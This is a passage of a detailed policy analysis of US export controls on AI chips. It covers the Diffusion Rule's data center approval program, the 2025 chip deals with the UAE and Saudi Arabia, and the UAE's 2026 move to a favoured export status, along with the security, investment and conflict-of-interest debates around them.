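Lawyers warned early that approval would be hard work. Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* described a considerable application process followed by strict compliance and reporting duties. Hughes Hubbard & Reed advised companies seeking national approval to rethink their compliance programs and their business with arms-embargoed countries. BIS expected only ten applications under the 2024 rule. Its paperwork estimate placed them in a filing system where the average submission took 29.4 minutes, though listing a large data center's customers could take that long by itself.

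BIS replied that operators would do this work once, and exporters would then avoid a separate license for each shipment. That makes the work worthwhile for a company building a large data center over several years, but not for one that buys chips once. The Diffusion Rule partly addressed this problem by letting small buyers skip the license.

The country limits drew stronger opposition. According to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, Nvidia and AMD argued that the rule could push countries toward Chinese technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they couldn't necessarily rely on the United States for AI. The European Commission objected that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the partner list, even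 though the EU is a single market.

BIS had tried to address some of these concerns in the rule itself. The rule still let buyers in the middle group develop models short of the frontier, and it put no new restrictions on using the most advanced models over the internet. Neither provision helps a government that wants control over its own supply. The companies' warning about China was self-interested, since they wanted to sell more chips, but a buyer facing a quota does have a reason to look for another seller.

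Security analysts worried more about who was using chips in foreign data centers. In ChinaTalk's discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the Diffusion Rule appeared, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis pointed to Malaysia. It had added about three gigawatts of capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and much of it was for Chinese companies. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant for the research organization RAND, described a cluster of Nvidia chips across the street from a data center run by a Chinese company, with the same firm involved in both.

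The approval program partly addressed these worries by requiring operators to name their customers and admit inspectors. But operators wrote the customer lists and six-monthly reports themselves. The 2024 rule allowed visits as needed but set no minimum number, so a site might go years without a visit.

The best defense of the program is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could require more than the minimum. It could make outside monitoring a condition of approval, read the underlying records and stop further sales if it found a problem. Doing so would have depended on staff and political will, which a regulation can't guarantee. BIS conceded in the Diffusion Rule that some risk of theft or diversion remained even with an approved buyer in an allied country.

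### Whether BIS approved any data center

The evidence suggests that BIS approved few data centers, if any. It had only 103 days to review applications before the Diffusion Rule changed the data center program, and four departments had to examine each one. BIS's October 2024 list of approved buyers included no data centers, but this is weak evidence because the list dates from the day the program took effect. All eleven entries, ten in China and one in India, were approved under the older program.

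On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace it, as Pillsbury recounts. BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Companies then had little reason to apply for data center approval. Yet the rule's text, with its detailed requirements for that approval, was still in the regulations in early 2026, as Baker McKenzie noted.

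The United States meanwhile licensed large chip sales to the Gulf one by one. Officials also drafted a replacement for the Diffusion Rule that revived several parts of the approval program. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the draft would have quickly approved purchases of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have had to disclose their business and allow American inspections. For 200,000 chips or more in one country, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the operator would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure.

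The investment condition would have roughly doubled the cost of a project without making its chips safer. The Commerce Department sent the draft to other agencies in late February 2026 and withdrew it within weeks. An official told Reuters that the draft had never gone beyond an early stage.

BIS removed the data center program in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that rule states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The universal and national approvals were therefore probably never used. A narrower form of advance approval remains for the United Arab Emirates, where sales need no license if they involve only certain preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight.

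## Agreeing terms with a government: the 2025 deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

In 2025 the United States reached agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that made large sales of AI chips possible. Exports of advanced chips to both states had required licenses since 2023. Both had money and cheap electricity for data centers, and both did business with China. American officials negotiated with each government instead of applying published criteria like those of the data center program, and they did not publish most of the terms. Some of the best-known figures, including the UAE's reported quota of 500,000 chips a year, come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

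### The agreement between Microsoft and G42

The first detailed terms for the UAE were in a contract between two companies. G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president. G42 had used equipment from China's Huawei and invested in other Chinese firms. According to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024), G42 reached an understanding with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2023 that it would reduce its presence in China or face possible penalties.

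Microsoft (2024) announced in April that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and take a seat on its board. G42 would move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The US and UAE governments advised on the text, but neither was a party to it. The agreement covers physical security, cybersecurity, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer screening.

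The full text of Microsoft's agreement with G42 is not public, but Microsoft executives described parts of it to Reuters for *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), published by Free Malaysia Today. G42 would check who was using Microsoft's technology and stop Chinese firms from training AI models with it. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could impose financial penalties through arbitration in London, then seize G42's assets in many countries without relying on Emirati courts.

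Members of an AI agreement could put a similar clause in their sales contracts to give sellers a remedy besides stopping future shipments. The weakness is that Microsoft would decide whether to punish G42, a company it partly owned and whose business it wanted.

Members of Congress doubted the arrangement from the start. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, complained that Congress had not received a full briefing. The House China Select Committee wanted an official intelligence assessment before the deal went ahead. G42 sold its Chinese investments, but Axios' *Scoop* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, took them over.

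BIS nevertheless licensed chips for a Microsoft data center in the UAE in September 2024. Axios reported some of the conditions, citing unnamed sources. Microsoft had to keep out staff from the arms-embargoed D:5 states, anyone working for an organization headquartered in China, and people on US blacklists. Nobody could use the chips to train models for people from D:5 states. Microsoft later said its licenses from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE.

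### The May 2025 framework with the UAE

Sheikh Tahnoon visited Washington in March 2025, partly to ask for easier access to Nvidia chips. During his trip the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. On May 13, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported that the two governments were discussing exports of 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. G42 would receive a fifth of them, and American companies building data centers in the UAE would receive the rest.

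Reuters reported the same quantities two days later, in an article carried by Malay Mail (2025), and added that the arrangement might last until 2030. Both reports relied on unnamed sources and described a draft that could still change. SemiAnalysis nevertheless called the 500,000 chips a guaranteed quota.

Over the life of the deal, G42 could have bought computing power equal to 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, according to Hawkins and colleagues' sources. They put this at about four times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed, which is consistent with the rule's 2027 cap of about 320,000 H100s for a company with national approval.

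The official text, the US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is a few paragraphs long and does not specify a number of chips. It provides for a 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, which must meet "robust US security standards" that the text does not define. The governments also agreed to make Emirati investment in the United States easier and to set up a working group within 30 days.

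One of Reuters' sources said that a working group would later settle the security requirements and decide what counted as an advanced chip. If so, the two presidents announced the project before their officials had agreed on its conditions. Announcing a deal this early weakens the supplier's bargaining position, because its negotiators can hardly abandon a sale that their president has already publicly endorsed.

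According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate the data centers. Only "US hyperscalers" (the largest American cloud companies) and approved cloud providers would have access to the computing power. The two governments would work together on screening customers.

Lennart Heim of RAND, quoted in The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025), estimated that 5 gigawatts could run up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200s. That many B200s would have the total processing performance (TPP) of about 5.7 million H100s, more than a hundred times the Diffusion Rule's ordinary per-country allowance.

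*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) added that approved Emirati organizations would follow physical and network security rules in a "Regulated Technology Environment", which later became G42's compliance scheme. Al Otaiba promised regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments, but did not name the auditors or the standard they would apply.

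According to Reuters' sources, the deal also required G42 to build a similar facility in the United States for every one it built in the UAE. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, later confirmed the principle publicly, saying that G42 would continue to match in the United States what it built at home (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*).

### The first licenses under the framework

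The framework did not authorize any shipments, so exporters still needed licenses. Microsoft received the first ones in September 2025. Its president, Brad Smith, said in Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) that the company was by then close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE.

The size of these licenses is easy to misread. Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), an Associated Press report, gave a figure of more than 60,000. Microsoft's own figure is 60,400 A100 equivalents, which it would ship as much faster GB300s. A GB300 combines Nvidia's B300 processors with a general-purpose chip. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a B300 has one of 54,000, so if Microsoft converted by TPP, the licenses covered:

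60,400 × 4,992 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 5,600 B300s

In October BIS licensed more Nvidia chips for American companies in the UAE, but none for G42. Reports based on the same Bloomberg story differ on the chips' value. TechInformed gives several billion dollars, while Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* gives tens of billions and puts the full reported quota of 500,000 chips in its headline. BIS gave its approval after the UAE committed to a "reciprocal investment amount" in the United States, and Tom's Hardware reports that each side was expected to match the other dollar for dollar.

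### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia's talks began with investment too. In Riyadh on May 13, 2025, President Trump announced a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, had just launched an AI company, Humain. According to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*, Humain and Nvidia planned up to 500 megawatts of data centers over five years, enough for several hundred thousand Nvidia chips. Humain could not import the chips without US licenses, and American officials were still considering a wider agreement on Saudi access.

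The governments concluded that agreement in November, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. They first signed a memorandum on AI. The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) quotes the White House as saying that the memorandum gives the kingdom American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". The quoted phrase states an aim without specifying what a Saudi data center operator must do.

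On November 19, the Saudi and US foreign ministers signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’*. AGSI notes that it covers the supply of advanced semiconductors. Bloomberg's *US Plans to Approve Sale of Chips to Saudi AI Venture Humain* (2025) cites unnamed people as saying that the United States would look favorably on sales up to a negotiated volume. Neither government appears to have published that volume.

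At the same time, Humain announced plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia products over three years, including some in the United States, according to The Daily Star's *Saudi AI firm Humain inks Nvidia deal*. Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* also lists a 100-megawatt data center with AMD and Cisco that could grow to 1 gigawatt, a 2-gigawatt project with Luma AI and a partnership with Elon Musk's xAI. Some of these projects may share chips or sites, so adding them together could overstate the total.

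### The approvals of November 19, 2025

On the day of the Saudi signing, the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Humain, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. This was a bigger change than the earlier licenses for the UAE, because the chips would go to companies that the two Gulf states controlled.

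If each GB300 counts as one B300, 35,000 of them have a combined TPP of 1.89 billion, equivalent to about 119,000 H100s. The Diffusion Rule would have let a company with national approval own chips with a combined TPP of up to 1.9 billion in early 2026. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* does not explain why it chose 35,000. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that officials who had rejected the rule may still have used its calculations.

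The statement makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It adds that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and will monitor compliance. The public therefore knows the buyers, the maximum quantity and the agency in charge. The Commerce Department has not published:

- the security standard that the data centers must meet;
- what the companies must report, and how often;
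- whether American inspectors may visit, and whether they must give notice;
- which customers may use the chips, and for what;
- what happens if a company breaks the terms.

BIS may have settled all of this privately, but the word "engaging" suggests that it was still discussing the requirements when the department announced the approvals.

Supporters of the sales also found this unsatisfactory. Mohammed Soliman welcomed the approvals in a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, but asked the department to publish its requirements. Chipmakers and data center operators could then plan around them, and other countries would know what they had to do. He also wanted a timetable for deliveries, because chips lose much of their value if they arrive a year late.

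### Saudi Arabia's position in late 2026

Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 received equal approvals in November 2025. In July 2026, however, BIS gave the UAE a standing export status that exempts some of its companies from needing licenses. Saudi Arabia still depends on a license that BIS can revoke for a particular product or user (EnterpriseAM, *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its*, 2026).

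June Park, a political economist quoted there, attributes the gap partly to defense ties and compliance. The UAE is a US Major Defense Partner, a status only it and India hold. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities against smuggling. Park doubts that links to China explain the difference, since both countries have links that worry Congress. G42 gave up Huawei equipment, but Emirati state funds still invest in China. Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since September 2023.

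Humain had systems with Nvidia B300s and AMD MI355Xs in operation by September 2026, according to TelecomTV. In October it expanded its agreement with Nvidia to about 27,000 chips, as EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports. About 6,000 B300s would arrive in the last quarter of 2026, and 21,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips from mid-2027. Because Rubin chips are more powerful, the whole order could exceed the 35,000 GB300 equivalents that the Commerce Department approved, in which case Humain would need another license.

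Humain plans to build far beyond this order, aiming for 1.7 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 and 3 gigawatts by 2030. Nebius, a foreign AI cloud provider, signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at a site in Neom, and an unnamed American client would take another 50 megawatts of Humain's Rubin systems. In November the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, partly to buy chips for about 25 megawatts of capacity, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

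### Announced, licensed and delivered chips

The announcements in both countries covered far more chips than the licenses did, and reliable figures for deliveries are scarce. The quantities below are converted to approximate H100 equivalents using total processing performance (TPP). Where a source does not name the chip, the range runs from the value for B200s to the value for B300s.

| Stage | Buyer | Quantity | Approximate H100s | Date | Source |
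|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, from unnamed people | All buyers in the UAE | 500,000 chips a year | 1.1–1.7 million a year | May 2025 | Malay Mail |
| Draft, from unnamed people | G42's share | 100,000 chips a year | 230,000–340,000 a year | May 2025 | Malay Mail |
| Announced | Humain, partly in the US | Up to 600,000 Nvidia products over three years | Not clear | November 2025 | The Daily Star |
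| Announced | Humain | About 27,000 Nvidia chips | Not clear | October 2026 | EnterpriseAM |
| Licensed | Microsoft in the UAE | 60,400 A100 equivalents | 19,000 | September 2025 | Microsoft |
| Licensed | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | 119,000 | November 2025 | US Commerce Department |
| Licensed | Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | 119,000 | November 2025 | US Commerce Department |
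| Delivered | Microsoft in the UAE | 21,500 A100 equivalents | 6,800 | Before the 2025 licenses | Microsoft |
| Delivered | Humain | B300 and MI355X systems, no count | Not clear | September 2026 | TelecomTV |

The only other count of delivered chips comes from CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026), a minor source whose figure nobody seems to have confirmed.

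Data center capacity gives a rough check on these figures. The Middle East Institute memo assumes that 1 gigawatt supports about 500,000 chips, so G42's 35,000 approved chips would need about 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the planned campus. In June 2026 the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026) said that the first 500 megawatts would start operating by the end of the year. Using all of that capacity would take about 250,000 chips, about seven times the number approved for G42. Most of those chips would have to come through American companies or under the UAE's new status.

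### Arguments over the deals

Supporters say the sales keep the Gulf states using American technology. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that China was catching up fast and that American companies were "no longer the only game in town". Fortune (2025) describes a similar aim in Saudi Arabia, where China has been investing in digital infrastructure.

But buying American chips does not require a country to cut ties with China. Soliman, who supports the deals, says in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* that the UAE can strengthen its technology partnership with the United States while keeping its trade with China. The agreements may usefully separate particular companies and data centers from Chinese suppliers, but they leave the country's other ties in place. The argument would also change under an AI agreement that included China. Members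 would still want to keep outside states from buying from suppliers outside the agreement, but they would have no common interest in American sales.

Critics worry most about diversion. Sacks replied that AI servers are too big to smuggle like "diamonds" in "a briefcase", and that a security agreement with regular checks would solve the problem. He is probably right about smuggling, but the size of the servers doesn't prevent remote access. Hawkins and colleagues reported in May 2025 that China hawks in Washington feared China would use the chips remotely, and that it was unclear whether the administration would stop Emirati data centers from training Chinese models. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, asked for "verifiable guardrails" before any more agreements.

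The administration's main answer was that Americans would run the data centers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that any such data center abroad would have to work with an operator approved by the US government, such as Microsoft, Google or Oracle. An American operator has more to lose from breaking US law than a foreign one, and BIS can reach its managers and records more easily. This answer works for the 80% of the reported UAE quota meant for American companies. It is less convincing for the chips that G42 and Humain can buy for themselves, unless the unpublished terms require them to use an American operator too.

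Critics also object to moving so much computing power abroad. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer warned that the UAE deal could undermine AI development in the United States. He and seven other Democratic senators later asked for protections for human rights and against exports to Russia and China. In the memo, by contrast, Soliman argues that building overseas adds to the total computing power available to American companies. The promise to match each Emirati facility with one in the United States also partly answers Schumer's concern.

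Matching does not make the overseas sites safer, because a host government can still seize a data center and an enemy can still attack it. In March 2026, strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services data center zones in the UAE, and in September the company said it could not restore data stored in only one of its zones there, according to EnterpriseAM. Park thinks it reasonable to ask whether the risk of attack should affect access to chips. None of the published terms cover that risk.

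All these arguments are harder to settle because the terms are secret. A government has good reason to hide details of a data center's defenses that would help an attacker, but less reason to hide the standard they must meet or the number of inspections. BIS published similar requirements for its data center program. The secrecy also encourages suspicion about motives. An Abu Dhabi investment vehicle bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million, and Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals. Without seeing the terms, outsiders can't judge whether the UAE received easier conditions than its security record deserved.

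### What the known terms limit

The known terms come from several agreements and licenses, so a condition placed on Microsoft in 2024 may not bind G42 or Humain today. Most of the known terms are security or commercial terms.

| Kind | Term | Who accepted it | How it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Customer screening; access only for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | The UAE, for the Abu Dhabi campus | Commerce Department release |
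| Security | Audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments | Approved Emirati organizations | Statement by the UAE ambassador |
| Security | No staff from D:5 states or blacklisted organizations on site | Microsoft, in its 2024 license | Unnamed sources |
| Security | Unspecified security and reporting requirements | G42 and Humain | Commerce Department statement |
| Safeguard, in part | No model training for Chinese firms or people from D:5 states | G42 and Microsoft | Microsoft executives and unnamed sources |
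| Commercial | A similar US facility for each one in the UAE | G42 | Unnamed sources; principle confirmed by G42 |
| Commercial | $1.4 trillion of investment in the US over ten years | The UAE | Public pledge |
| Commercial | $600 billion of investment in the US | Saudi Arabia | Public pledge |

Hawkins and colleagues report that the UAE's investment pledge helped its case for more chips, and the October 2025 licenses reportedly followed a specific investment commitment. The pledges are not necessarily legal conditions of the licenses, however. Few other states could invest on this scale. If members of an AI agreement also tied chip sales to investment, a poor state that kept every rule could get fewer chips than a rich one with a worse record. An offer meant to reward compliance would need to leave investment out of its terms.

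No published term in either deal limits the size or abilities of the models that users may train. The ban on training models for Chinese firms comes closest, but it applies only to those customers. G42 develops its own models, including the Arabic and English model Jais, and the ban would not stop it from training a much larger one for itself. On the assumptions in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 35,000 GB300s could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in a few hours, and a limit a hundred times higher in about two weeks.

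The unpublished requirements could include a cap on training, but this seems unlikely. American officials defended the deals as a way to spread American AI and keep chips from China, and they gave no sign of wanting to restrain Emirati or Saudi developers. A supplier that wanted a cap would have to negotiate it before announcing how many chips it would sell, while it could still refuse to sell them.

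## Raising a state's export status: the UAE in 2026

On July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the United Arab Emirates into country group A:5, which is for close US partners. It also removed the UAE from two groups for states that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons. The 2025 agreements had led to licenses for particular sales, but under the new rule some buyers in the UAE no longer needed licenses for advanced chips.

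Most A:5 states belong to the multilateral export control regimes, groups of supplier states that coordinate controls on arms, missiles, nuclear goods, and chemical and biological materials. The UAE is the only A:5 state that does not, according to the Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The rule is the nearest US parallel to the ozone treaty's exception because it gives an outsider a status otherwise held by members.

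The parallel is loose because the regimes do not ban trade with non-members, and A:5 is an American list, so other suppliers can keep treating the UAE as before. According to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report, Emirati officials cited a different precedent, India, which gained better trade treatment after the United States named it a Major Defense Partner in 2016. But India had joined three of the four main regimes before it entered A:5 in 2018.

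### Who can buy without a license

Joining A:5 and leaving the missile group would normally have freed every ordinary buyer in the UAE from the chip license requirement. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE anyway, then exempted the recipients on a list. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who qualifies:

| Recipient in the UAE | Treatment | End date |
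|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defense ministry and armed forces | No license for advanced chips; easier access to military and dual-use goods | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Same as government agencies | None |
| G42 and its computing company Core42 | No license for advanced chips | April 6, 2027 |
| Other companies that BIS approves | Depends on the approval | Depends on the approval |
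| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | License needed, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | None |
| Everyone else, including state-owned companies and government contractors | License needed | None |

The final recipient and every end user must be on the list, but intermediaries such as resellers and shipping companies need not be. A Dubai distributor could buy servers for Microsoft without a license, but Microsoft would need one to transfer those servers to an unlisted Emirati bank. An Emirati bank still needs a license to buy advanced chips, while a German bank generally does not, so Hindustan Times overstates the UAE's status on chips when it describes the country as now being treated like European countries, South Korea and India.

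BIS did not explain whether a customer who rents computing power counts as an end user. If renters do count, G42 could hardly run a commercial cloud on license-free chips, since few of its customers would be on the list. BIS probably meant the organizations that hold the chips, which would fit its earlier advice that renting out capacity is not an export. On that reading, the list controls who may own the chips, and most questions of remote access fall under other rules.

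Companies on the list are still subject to US controls on particular uses and users. For example, they need a license to pass chips to a Chinese firm's Emirati subsidiary. Since November 2026 these controls have also limited how much computing power data centers may rent to Chinese companies.

An unlisted company can apply for approval by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS has another five days to tell the applicant. This is much faster than most such reviews. The decision depends on US security and foreign policy interests, including the company's ability to comply and its record. The process gives no named role to the Departments of Defense and Energy, which sat on the committee for the data center program. National Law Review's *BIS Eases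 US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process "undefined", and BIS published no equivalent of the data center program's long list of required disclosures.

Emirati government agencies received the broadest approval. They can receive any number of advanced chips, with no end date and without applying. This makes some sense for a defense partner, but an AI agreement would need stricter terms, because a military data center is about the hardest place for a foreign inspector to enter.

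### The 270 days for G42 and Core42

G42 and Core42 received approval for 270 days from the date the rule took effect. July 10 left 21 days in that month, and the eight months from August to March add 243:

21 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 31 + 28 + 31 = 264 days to March 31, 2027

Six more days give April 6, 2027, the date in the rule.

If the companies have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must use the advisory opinion process to keep their approval. BIS has 35 days to decide and reply, so they would need to apply by about March 2. Both approvals also end automatically on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so BIS may have to act even if the companies do become U.S. companies.

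BIS did not define a US company for this purpose. The test for the eight American firms on the list is where they have their headquarters. Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that Emirati officials had indicated G42 would become a US company owned mostly by American investors. G42 could presumably sell a majority of its shares to Americans and keep its managers in Abu Dhabi, and BIS would then have to decide whether it counted as a US company.

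American ownership would give US authorities more power over the company, its executives and its records, but the data centers would stay in the UAE, under the Emirati government's physical control. American ownership also would not restrict which models G42 trains, because US law sets no general limit on training.

This temporary approval resembles the ozone treaty's practice more closely than the country's new status does. The ozone Parties usually granted exemptions for about a year to states that were finishing ratification, and BIS gave G42 nine months of access while it tried to become an American company. But the ozone applicants had to show that they already kept the rules, and BIS published no finding that G42 had done so. BIS also published no limit on how much G42 could buy, whereas the company's November 2025 approval was capped at the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s.

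The change may also have weakened the conditions on those purchases. BIS had attached security and reporting requirements to the 2025 approvals. License conditions don't cover chips that G42 buys without a license, so equivalent requirements would have to come from the unpublished parts of the 2025 framework or from a contract with the seller.

### What the November 2026 rule changed

Under the July exemption, G42's access to Nvidia's best chips depended on a statement of enforcement policy. Entry 3A090 of the US control list has one paragraph for the most powerful chips, such as the H100, and another for less powerful ones. As Mondaq points out, BIS changed the regulation itself only for the less powerful chips. For the most powerful ones, BIS left the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement in the text and said in the introduction to the July rule that it would not enforce that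 requirement against listed recipients.

In November BIS formally removed the worldwide requirement. That change alone would probably have let any ordinary Emirati company buy the most powerful chips without a license, because the UAE was no longer in a group whose members needed one. But the rule also set separate terms for the UAE, which Holland & Knight describe as a "new license requirement" and which exempt preapproved buyers.

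Other accounts do not list the UAE requirement as new. According to the summary of the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule adds only five countries to the "current license requirements", and the UAE is not one of them. Morrison Foerster lists the same five. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) also counts five additions to the roughly 40 countries where buyers already needed licenses.

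Both descriptions can be right. Unlisted Emirati buyers needed a license in the summer of 2026 and still needed one in December, so little changed for them in practice. But once the worldwide requirement was gone, BIS needed a separate legal basis to require licenses for the most powerful chips in the UAE. The requirement is probably a new regulation that continues an old policy. The exception for approved recipients also carried over, and nothing in these accounts suggests that G42 and Core42 gained more time.

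### Military partnership, trade and export controls

BIS gave several reasons for the UAE's new status, and most had little to do with chips. The United States and the UAE had worked together for decades against Iran and the armed groups it supports. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and the UAE had "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. BIS also cited the UAE's position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States.

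The remaining reasons concerned diversion. BIS called the UAE a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods and pointed to the export control officer BIS has there. In a press release, it also cited the UAE's commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of US technology. These reasons are relevant, but BIS gave no figures for refused licenses, seizures or prosecutions to support them, and it did not report the results of any data center inspection.

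The ozone Parties applied a narrower test:

| | Ozone treaty's exception | UAE's status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main ground | The state already met the treaty's limits | Military and commercial ties, and a commitment against diversion |
| Published evidence | The state's figures for production, imports and exports | A general description of its export controls |
| Who decided | A meeting of all the Parties | The US Commerce Department |
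| Who benefited | The whole state | Government agencies and listed companies |
| Duration | Usually about a year | Open-ended, except for G42 and Core42 |

Even the ozone test was far from rigorous, because nobody verified the figures. But an applicant knew what it had to show, and a state with no military value to anyone could pass. A country that wanted to copy the UAE would learn from the July rule that it should help the United States in a war, invest heavily there and improve its export controls, but not how good those controls had to be.

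The timing also suggests that politics decided the matter. Emirati officials had sought better access to chips since the last two years of the Biden administration. Semafor reports that earlier administrations had held back because they feared the technology would leak to China. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, Emirati officials approached the White House again after the war began and were better received. The UAE had at first lobbied against the war but joined it after Iranian drones attacked the country. An American official said that the UAE's decision to fight had shown it was a reliable ally. BIS identified no recent improvement in Emirati export controls that would explain why it acted in July.

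Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that being a great partner against Iran did not necessarily show that the UAE could keep a data center secure. This is a strong objection, because fighting a war and screening cloud customers take different skills. But a defense partnership is still some evidence about security, because armed forces that share secrets and equipment learn how well their partners protect them. A government that depends on American weapons also has a lot to lose if Washington catches it passing chips to China.

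Compliance was probably a minimum requirement. BIS might well have refused the UAE if the country's export controls had been very poor, and it kept the license requirement for companies not on its list, which would make little sense if it trusted the whole country. The list is a security measure, since most of the companies on it are American and US authorities can prosecute them. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* makes the best argument for the change, which is that US rules had treated a close security partner like a serious diversion risk.

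The published decision relied even less on the kind of safeguards an AI agreement would need. The rule does not limit training, cap the number of chips or schedule inspections. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* identifies one condition on the approvals, the UAE's renewed commitment to match its domestic AI infrastructure with investment in the United States, but that condition is commercial. The November rule gave somewhat more weight to countries' conduct, because BIS warned that it might downgrade those that tolerated evasion.

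### Saudi Arabia and Israel

No other Middle Eastern state has the UAE's status. Saudi Arabia is not in A:5, and its AI company Humain still needs licenses.

Israel is also outside the group, although it fought in the same campaign against Iran. But it belongs to A:6, and BIS also exempts ordinary buyers there from the chip license requirement. An Israeli bank can therefore buy chips more easily than an Emirati one, while the Emirati defense ministry has easier access to some American military goods than its Israeli counterpart. The November rule added another difference. Holland & Knight note that because Israel is in neither A:5 nor the group for members of the main arms-control regime, its chip designers can't qualify as "authorized", a status that makes it easier to have advanced chips manufactured.

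### The Emirati stake in a Trump family company

Critics have also asked whether private business influenced the decision. Four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, and other investors agreed to buy a 49% stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. In financial disclosures released in June 2026, Trump reported receiving $263 million from the sale, according to Hindustan Times.

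Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, connected the purchase to the new rule in a statement quoted by Freifeld. She said that the "UAE royal behind G42 and MGX" had secretly bought the stake, and that the Commerce Department was now giving G42 chips without licenses and promising to favor MGX, despite reported concerns that sensitive technology could reach China. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said at a House hearing that the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme".

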